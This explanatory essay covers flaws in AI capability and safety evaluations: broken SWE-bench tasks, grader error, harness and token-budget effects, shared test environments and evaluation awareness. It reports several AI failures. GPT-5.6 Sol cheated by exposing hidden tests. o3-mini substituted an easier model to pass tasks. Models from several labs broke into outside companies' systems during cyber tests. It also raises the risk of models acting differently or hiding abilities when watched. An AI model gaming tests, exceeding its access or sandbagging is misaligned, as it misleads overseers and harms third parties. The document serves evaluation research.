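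*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best published score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as they should if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

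The screening missed a good deal. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks, had material faults:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on one particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.
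- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. In one case the original developers had fixed three problems at once, and the model was told about only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model had failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 tasks outside the audit could have the opposite fault, tests so weak that a wrong fix passes, which an audit of failures is poorly suited to finding.

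Another error pushed scores up. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks, so the models' training data must have included this material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's documentation. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible for a model that hadn't seen the answers, such a model could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, but that figure doesn't show whether the model solved nearly every sound task or reproduced memorised answers to some faulty ones.

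These errors mattered for safety because OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it classifies models by their dangerous capabilities. The benchmark was one of several tests for Medium risk in "model autonomy". OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, attributes o3-mini's Medium rating to its performance on this benchmark. The model solved 61% of the tasks with OpenAI's own tools, and it was the first OpenAI model rated Medium in this category. OpenAI could still release it, because the framework at the time allowed deployment of models rated Medium with safeguards in place. In August 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 listed SWE-bench Verified first among six tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. It reported that GPT-5 did not meet the threshold for High risk, and repeated that the human-checked tasks help to ensure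 accurate grading.

Tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is. When deciding whether to add safeguards, this is more dangerous than overstating its capability. The error probably didn't change the classification of either o3-mini or GPT-5. OpenAI kept o3-mini below High because the model did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, and GPT-5 solved only about 2% of a set of problems that had each delayed OpenAI's own researchers by at least a day. But OpenAI had results from several tests, and a smaller evaluator that relied only on the most popular one would have had no other results to check it against.

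The replacement had similar problems. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also tracked the new set on its dashboard of model scores to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation.

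By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the top model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. Some of those tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Some models were also copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

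### Whether a flawed test can still rank models

A faulty test can still rank models correctly. A task that no model can pass lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. OpenAI itself says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. GPT-4o was then solving about a third of the tasks, so most of the 418 tasks outside the faulty 82 were still unsolved, and a better model could score higher by solving them.

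This defence gets weaker as models improve. Suppose one model solves 400 of the 418 other tasks and none of the faulty ones, for a score of 80%. A second model solves only 385 of the 418 but also passes 25 of the faulty tasks because their answers were in its training data, so it scores 82% and ranks first despite being worse at programming. Near the top of the scale, so few sound tasks remain unsolved that the faulty ones can determine the ranking. Safety evaluators usually care most about the leading models, and a test can misrank these while still working well for the rest.

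A second defence, which has considerable merit, is that people found these faults because the tests were public. OpenAI's engineers could compare each description with its tests and its reference solution. Artificial Analysis could see models copying answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Outsiders could not have checked DualChem, the chemistry test set that Scale AI keeps private, in the same way.

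But publication also let the answers into training data, which was half of OpenAI's case for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. The faults weren't found quickly, either. OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores eighteen months after the benchmark's release, and in that time the benchmark contributed to at least two safety classifications. OpenAI already knew what kinds of fault to look for, because it had built the set to remove them. Public access made the discovery possible, but an audit also required a reason to doubt the scores and enough money to hire several experienced engineers for each task, which few users of a free benchmark had.

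### Checking an automatic grader against people

SWE-bench grades solutions automatically using the developers' tests, which account for much of the benchmark's appeal. These tests also illustrate the Network's warning that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. The developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. Using them as a grader therefore measures whether a model can write code that passes these tests, rather than whether it can fix the problem.

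The same pressure affects the choice between types of test. To score the biology trial, staff had to collect samples, disguise which group they came from, count cells and measure viruses over eight weeks. A program can mark a thousand multiple-choice questions in seconds. If a standard requires automatic scoring, as AISI's standard for autonomous systems does, it allows the questions but rules out the trial. The requirement therefore favours tests of knowledge over tests of practical skill, even if nobody decided that knowledge matters more.

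A sound check of a language-model grader starts with a sample of transcripts from every model, language and type of task in the evaluation. At least two people mark each transcript without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's. The evaluator first compares these people's marks with each other, because if they often disagree, the marking instructions need revising before anyone can judge the grader. The evaluator then counts the harmful outputs that the grader misses separately from the harmless outputs that it flags.

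Simple agreement can be misleading. If people judge 20 out of 200 transcripts harmful, a grader that calls everything harmless agrees with them 90% of the time and is useless. Now take a better grader that catches 80% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. When 10% of a model's outputs are harmful, the reported rate is

0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%

If a safer model produces harmful outputs 2% of the time, the reported rate is 0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%. The true rate fell by four-fifths, but the reported rate fell by only about half. An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true rates of 10% and 2% by subtracting 5 points from each reported rate and dividing by 0.75 (the gap between 80% and 5%). This correction works only if the error rates are the same for both models. In the multilingual tests in the Network's joint exercise, graders' leniency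 varied by language and type of risk, which suggests that evaluators should check each time whether the error rates match.

In OpenAI's safety tests, an automatic grader passed o3-mini on some attempts at tasks related to acquiring resources, such as setting up a server to run a particular language model. OpenAI inspected every passing attempt by hand and found that major parts were missing. In several, o3-mini had substituted an easier model for the one the task specified. OpenAI didn't count these attempts as passes. Inspecting only the passes protects against overstating a capability, but someone would have to read the failures to find out whether the grader had also rejected good work. METR did something like this for GPT-5, according to the OpenAI system card. It identified at least seven tasks that the model never solved and where it was confident that the model, rather than a fault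 in the test, was responsible.

The SWE-bench Pro audit compared machines with people on a harder job, judging the tasks themselves. After an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents and a researcher concluded that 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken (27.4%), while panels of five engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). They disagreed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI had the engineers form a view before reading the agents' analysis, but let them read it before giving a final label, so the two sets of judgements were not fully independent and the real gap may be larger.

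### From marks to a score

Most safety benchmarks reduce their results to a single pass rate. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks (79%) scored models mainly or entirely by the proportion of outputs in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. This treats a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as equal failures if both count as harmful. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and the builders of 14 of those justified their scale with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

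A pass rate is easy to explain and compute, but it can discard most of what a test observed. In the biology trial, the pass-or-fail result for the core sequence showed no benefit from the models, but the record of individual steps showed that people with models generally got further. Those steps matter to anyone worried that an attacker will keep trying until everything works.

Yu and colleagues also object to calling a pass rate a probability of harm, because the pass rate depends on which prompts the builders chose. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language, so its failure rate was about twice as high for the second category. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common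 in a large collection of real conversations. The adjusted estimates are roughly 1 in 90,000 queries for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference.

The adjustment assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test requests. It is also unsuited to rare catastrophes, because hardly anyone asks for help with a biological weapon and the adjusted figure would be close to zero even if the model always helped. A scoring rule for that threat has to include the severity of the outcome.

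How much a scoring rule can matter is clearest in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In some attempts it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

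| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model does equally well on tasks where it cheats and where it doesn't |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Finding the exploit is as good as doing the task |

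Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours. It cheats in four attempts, and of the other six, it succeeds in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is below 12 hours under the first rule and above 12 hours under the other two.

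Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it was not a neutral choice. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much honest work the model can do, since a customer who receives a rigged result hasn't received the work. An evaluator who worries that a model will get around its restrictions has more reason to treat a successful exploit as evidence of ability.

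METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable response to a test that no longer worked, but the other benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

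The standard rule would have mattered less for earlier models, because METR had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested with the same type of agent. An evaluator could have used the rule for years without learning how much the score depended on it. Even with an agreed rule, the score could still vary, since METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats.

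## Assumptions fixed by prompts, tools and the test environment

A prompt can change how often a model cheats, as METR suspects, and how much of the model's ability shows up in the score. The tools, the amount of text the model may use, and the machines it works on can also affect how much of that ability shows up. Anyone who compares two models has to decide which of these to hold constant.

### What to hold constant between models

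The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a rule to score every model in the same way, but to hold prompts and settings constant only if the question requires it. For example, a security firm choosing between two models for a product built around one prompt should test both with that prompt. The institute in the hacking example wants to know what an attacker could do with each model. Because an attacker would keep rewriting the prompt until it worked, the institute should look for a prompt that suits each model.

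Using the same prompt for every model is often less fair than it looks, because evaluators usually write it while testing one particular model. Suppose an institute spends a week writing instructions for model A and rewrites a sentence that A misinterprets. It then runs model B with the finished prompt. If B scores lower, part of the gap may be because the institute adjusted the wording for A but not for B.

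If each model gets its own best prompt, evaluators have some control over the result. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, and chance independently moves each score by about 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. A developer that tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a rival's therefore gains about 3 points by chance, plus any real improvement from the extra work.

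Published scores can also change with the test conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it in September 2026. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, saying that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. Some of the edits raised a competitor's scores. Chen suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure, which would help readers tell a correction from a more flattering choice of settings.

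### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

Evaluators usually guard against this by tuning on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another, which is why the Network splits tasks into exploration, tuning and final sets. If a prompt scored higher on the tuning tasks by luck, the 3 undeserved points should disappear on new tasks. The Network calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also wants evaluators to record every setting they tried, including those they dropped, so that others can judge whether the final choice was fair.

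The Decoder describes an extreme case of fitting a harness to known tasks. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a puzzle game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Anyone who saw only the first score would have credited the model with a skill supplied by the people who built the harness.

Using some tasks for tuning leaves fewer for the final score, which makes that score noisier. If a model's true success rate is 35% and it gets one attempt at each of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.4 points. If the institute keeps only 40 of those tasks for the final run, it rises to about 7.5 points. More attempts at each task would reduce the error, but they can't make up for having fewer kinds of task. A small institute may reasonably decide to tune less and keep more tasks for the final score.

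A split also does not equalise the effort that goes into each model. AISI deals with this partly by standardising how its teams search for a good prompt, while leaving the prompt itself open. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* sets out a checklist for choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping the tuning data separate. Researchers report the ideas that failed as well as those that worked. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms. If evaluators also gave each model the same number of days and trial runs, they could compare models fairly even though the final prompts differed.

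AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. AISI also varies elicitation to represent different attackers, since some would know how to build an elaborate agent and others would only type a question. A standard that prescribes one level of elicitation therefore assumes one kind of attacker.

Evaluators should record some test conditions even if nobody tunes them. Companies that host the same open model can serve it with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, and the Network warns that these differences may materially change the model's capabilities. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones and investigate large discrepancies. Evaluators should also state whether the model's safeguards were on, because a model that refuses a task can get the same failing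 mark as one that can't do it.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

A harness can affect a score even more than a prompt can. The clearest recent example is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a general reasoning test rather than a safety test. It uses turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline. People can solve every game, while leading models scored below 1% in March 2026.

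The foundation, a non-profit, chose a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who build software around it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this harness lowered its models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

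OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and to work from a summary when a conversation gets too long, a technique called compaction. When it enabled both features, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but its explanation is plausible. An interface that removes a model's memory will lower its score more if the model was trained to rely on that memory.

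The plain harness may also have been harder on models than on people. ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for both. Its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember why they had made their last move. However, ARC Prize thinks a truly general intelligence should cope with a minimal interface by deciding what to write down.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but must send to the model's provider. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

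| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At the same reasoning effort, switching harnesses changed the model's score by 36 to 81 points. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000. The score varied with reasoning effort by 45 points under the Standard harness but by only about 3 under the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who had studied reasoning effort under one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

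The 62.7% figure is suitable for comparing Astra with models tested through the same minimal interface, and it is well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% figure estimates what Astra can do with features that OpenAI built for it and that any developer can use. This second kind of figure is more useful for judging whether a model has a dangerous ability, because attackers have no reason to use the minimal interface. The 99.9% is also the highest of six results, and ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so its small lead over the other five means little.

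News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW admits that it made this mistake. The comparison greatly exaggerated the improvement between the models, because it included no semi-private score for Sol under the Provider Adapter.

Even 62.7% against 7.8% might not fairly measure the gap in ability if the Standard harness hurts the two models unequally. Other developers' models can also gain a lot from different software. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. *Schema* (2026) compares its own harness, where the model writes a program representing a game's rules, with the official one and with the developers' coding tools. It concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to do so. However, these harnesses do more of the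 task for the model than the Provider Adapter does. In one *Schema* experiment, removing a check on the model's revised rules let through a change that cut their agreement with past observations from 97.7% to 65.2%. A high score with such a check therefore reflects both the model and the software.

ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately and labels each one. This keeps a common basis for comparison without presenting those results as the limit of what a model can do. The same policy caps a run at $10,000, but even the cheapest Astra run cost over $17,000, so none of the twelve runs in the table could have been completed if ARC Prize had enforced the cap.

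### What a fixed token budget assumes

Most evaluators limit the resources an agent can use on a task, often by capping its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The cap keeps tests affordable and treats every model alike, but it relies on the assumption that a larger budget would not change the result much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this was roughly true of older models, which tended to lose track of the task, so a larger budget mostly added cost. The assumption began to fail with models released from November 2025.

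AISI ran some of its private hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security-testing company Irregular did a similar study with up to 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes just over four doublings, but the Network's joint exercise tried only one, from 2.5 million to 5 million, and saw almost no gain with its two weaker models.

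The effect is larger when evaluators convert success rates into time horizons. UK AISI uses an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI has said the longest task in this suite is 12 hours long. Still, a decision-maker who saw only the 2-hour figure would get a very different idea of what the models could do.

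A low token cap cuts off long tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours to complete. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure at 2.5 million shows little about whether a model has the necessary skills.

The token cap also distorts comparisons between model generations, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. This is a model-specific procedure effect in the earlier error model. AISI had estimated from tests at 2.5 million tokens that the cyber time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend at 50 million tokens is about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the earlier estimate, the doubling time would be about three months.

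There are still reasons to keep a fixed cap. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI has used a cap of 2.5 million tokens in its time-horizon series so that new results remain comparable with old ones. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon from its current tasks. The capped series can track how much models do with that many tokens, as long as readers don't treat the results as the most the models can do.

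A larger token budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though their average score is higher.

An attacker also would not need to be especially rich to use 50 million tokens. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Evaluators spend more because they repeat runs. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the size of AISI's suite in a later study, would cost about $3,550 per model at the average price. A smaller evaluator with many models to test might find this hard to afford, while an attacker needs only one success against one target.

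*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the later study, covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. It shows that a budget doesn't fully describe a model's opportunity to succeed. Letting a model submit more than one answer improved results on every benchmark in the main experiment. Telling it whether an answer was right helped most on a set of expert-knowledge questions and on SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the budget into several short attempts worked best on questions without a persistent environment, and worst on tasks where the model had to build on its earlier work.

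McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over a wide range of budgets, and comparing generations of models at matched points along it. The low end helps show what a poorly funded attacker could do, and the high end what a well-funded one could do. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound. A standard based on this advice would fix the range of budgets and the rules for submissions, but wouldn't need a single budget for every purpose. AISI is also trying to find the smallest informative budget by checking whether a model keeps reaching harder tasks as the budget grows.

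### When several laboratories share a test environment

The test environment is the set of machines, files and network connections that a model can use during a test. Building a convincing one takes specialist skill, so companies often use one built by a contractor. They then rely on the contractor to make it resemble the situation of interest closely enough for the score to be meaningful, and to keep the model away from real systems.

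In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that this separation had failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests supplied by Irregular. Both companies believed the model had no internet access, and Anthropic told the model so in its prompt. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic found them in July after beginning a review of 141,006 runs.

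Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Fortune (2026) also reports that Irregular had inadvertently allowed the internet access. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

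Anthropic, Meta and Google were therefore all using the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular could have made separate mistakes for different clients, so this doesn't show that one faulty setting caused all the incidents. The report on Google also connects Irregular with an incident at OpenAI. However, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case, in which a model itself overcame the isolation. UK AISI has also disclosed an incident, in which agents in a routine cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

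Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of a problem. It has since committed to more continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and more rigorous checks on contractors. The models' prompts had stated that there was no internet access, but Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

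The mistake was a problem for measurement as well as safety. A model that leaves the intended test may waste its budget on the wrong target or find help that the evaluator didn't mean to give it. Only six of the runs Anthropic reviewed involved unauthorised access, so the effect on average scores was probably tiny. That count doesn't include any runs that used the open connection harmlessly.

Laboratories that share a test environment also share its faults, though the average number of affected laboratories need not rise. Suppose each new environment has an independent 5% chance of an unnoticed connection to the outside. If three laboratories build their own, there is about a 14% chance that at least one has the fault, but only a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three do. If they share one environment, there is a 5% chance that all three have the fault and a 95% chance that none does. The average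 number of affected laboratories is 0.15 in both cases, but laboratories that share an environment can't discover the fault by comparing environments.

Sharing a test environment is worthwhile if the shared one is less likely to contain a fault than separate ones would be. Three laboratories that build one environment instead of three could spend the savings on checking it. If this reduced the chance of a fault from 5% to 1%, the average number of affected laboratories would fall from 0.15 to 0.03. If one laboratory found a fault and told the others, it could also be repaired for all of them.

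Qinghua Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, makes a similar case in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), written after the disclosures. Lu argues that teams should be able to reuse evaluation infrastructure together with the evidence that its controls work, so that they could concentrate on what is different about their own test. Lu expects this to make each additional evaluation cheaper to secure without weakening security.

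The evidence is the important part of this proposal because a client can check a record of who tested the network's connections, when and on which configuration, instead of relying on a contractor's assurance that the network is closed. Lu recommends that an independent verifier test whether restrictions work and repeat the test when the configuration changes. She also recommends an outer layer of protection that stays in place when evaluators relax safeguards inside the test, and controls that stop all related activity if real systems could be affected. Lu warns that agreement among several AI supervisors does not establish safety, because they may all rely on the same incorrect information.

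Lu leaves open which findings a second team can safely reuse and what further evidence that team needs. A finding that the test environment is isolated from the internet seems unsafe to reuse without a fresh check, because one setting can change the isolation, an error would affect outsiders, and testing the connections takes little effort compared with the evaluation. Evidence that the software correctly records a model's actions might remain valid for longer, provided nobody changes that software.

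Real attackers can look things up online, so a test without internet access may understate what they could achieve. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends reproducing the tools and services that a system would have when deployed, while isolating the test from live ones. The more closely an environment matches a particular deployment, the harder it is to compare the results with those from other tests. Singapore AISI suggests addressing this with shared reporting standards, which would let environments differ but require evaluators to describe the differences.

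### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and for most of each run they treated real systems as part of it. When signs emerged that the systems were real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. Still, the incidents suggest that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes it is being tested, which matters just as much when that belief is correct.

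Lu warns that a capable agent may change its behaviour or conceal abilities if it detects that someone is testing or monitoring it. This can make a score too high or too low, depending on what the test measures. In a test of whether a model follows safety rules, a model that behaves better under observation will look safer than it is, and in a test of hacking ability, a model that holds back will look less capable than it is. Either error is dangerous when evaluators compare the score with a threshold.

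A fixed format probably makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. If every institute uses the same opening instructions, tools and file layout, these become cues unrelated to the tasks. Developers may train later models on published examples of the format. New tasks would then prevent a model from remembering the answers, but it could still recognise the format. A second laboratory that repeats the procedure presents the same cues, so agreement between laboratories doesn't rule the problem out.

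Evaluators also cannot assume that recognising a test affects all models equally. Two models that would behave identically in normal use may get different scores if only one of them notices the cues. Changing the format for every test would make the cues less familiar, but it would also let differences in procedure affect comparisons, which a shared format prevents.

The Network asks evaluators to report cases in which a model's written reasoning mentions that it is in a test, and to discuss how this might affect the result. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and how to measure this remains an open research problem. An evaluator could run the same tasks in the standard format and in one that looks more like ordinary use. A large difference in behaviour would be a reason to distrust the standard score, though the new wording could also have caused it. Finding no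 difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognised both formats as tests.

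## Fixed procedures for safety training

Developers use safety tests during training and before release. If a new version of a model fails a test, they can change the training and run the test again. An error in the test can then change how the model behaves, as well as what people believe about it.

### From a written specification to a trained model

Safety training usually follows a set sequence, though developers differ in the details. Suppose a company wants its model to respond well to people who mention suicide. The company starts with a written specification, which might tell the model to show empathy, guide the person towards human help and withhold details of methods. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage from it that encourages Claude to behave the same way whether or not it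 thinks someone is testing it.

The company then collects example conversations with good replies and trains the model to imitate them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Next, people or a language model compare pairs of replies and choose the one that better fits the specification. From these choices the company trains a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, r. In the usual version, the scores of replies A and B predict which one a judge would prefer:

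probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the model directly on the preference pairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat and roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, an open training recipe.

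Finally, the company runs a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that earlier versions passed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build products on language models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It says a capability test should begin with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to improve, while a regression suite should stay near 100%. Capability tasks that the agent has mastered can move into the regression suite.

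### What repeatability makes possible

A high pass rate makes a test suite sensitive to new faults. With 200 tests, the standard error is 3.5 points for a model that passes half of them and 0.7 points for one that passes 99%, so a fall from 99% to 94% is hard to attribute to chance. Developers need this warning because fixing one fault can worsen another. For example, Chen and colleagues note that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change, can reinforce the model's existing bad tendencies.

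If the rest of the procedure stays the same, a developer can also trace a change in behaviour to a change in training. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends separating tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular intervention changed its behaviour.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of the second kind on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief. They had AI agents search for the best training method four times. The model, tests, graders and computing budget stayed the same, but the limits on what a method could include changed. They measured how much of the model's safety gap, its distance from a perfect score, each method closed. Raising a test score from 40% to 70%, for instance, closes half the gap.

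| What a training method could include | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data, including the model's own outputs | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term that pulls outputs towards those of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything within the study's general rules | 26.4% |

One change to the training objective made a large difference, but more freedom over the data had no clear effect. Each figure comes from a single search, so the difference between 6.0% and 4.5% could easily be chance. The results also give some idea of how much could be lost by fixing a training procedure too early. A company that had required supervised fine-tuning would have ruled out every method that closed more than 6% of the gap.

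### Refusals, graders and real use

The simplest safety test is to send a model one harmful request and check whether it refuses. A developer who relies on this test assumes that a refusal predicts how the model will behave in a long conversation. Business Standard describes a counterexample from Anthropic's November post, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having a second language model play the user and react to each answer, and counts the whole conversation as a failure if any reply is inappropriate.

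If one bad reply fails a whole conversation, the score depends on how long the conversations are. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn will fail 2% of one-turn conversations, about 10% of five-turn ones and 33% of twenty-turn ones. The risk may also rise as the user escalates. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) quotes Anthropic's warning that a model can handle the first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth. Scores for two versions of a model are therefore comparable only if both were tested on conversations of similar length.

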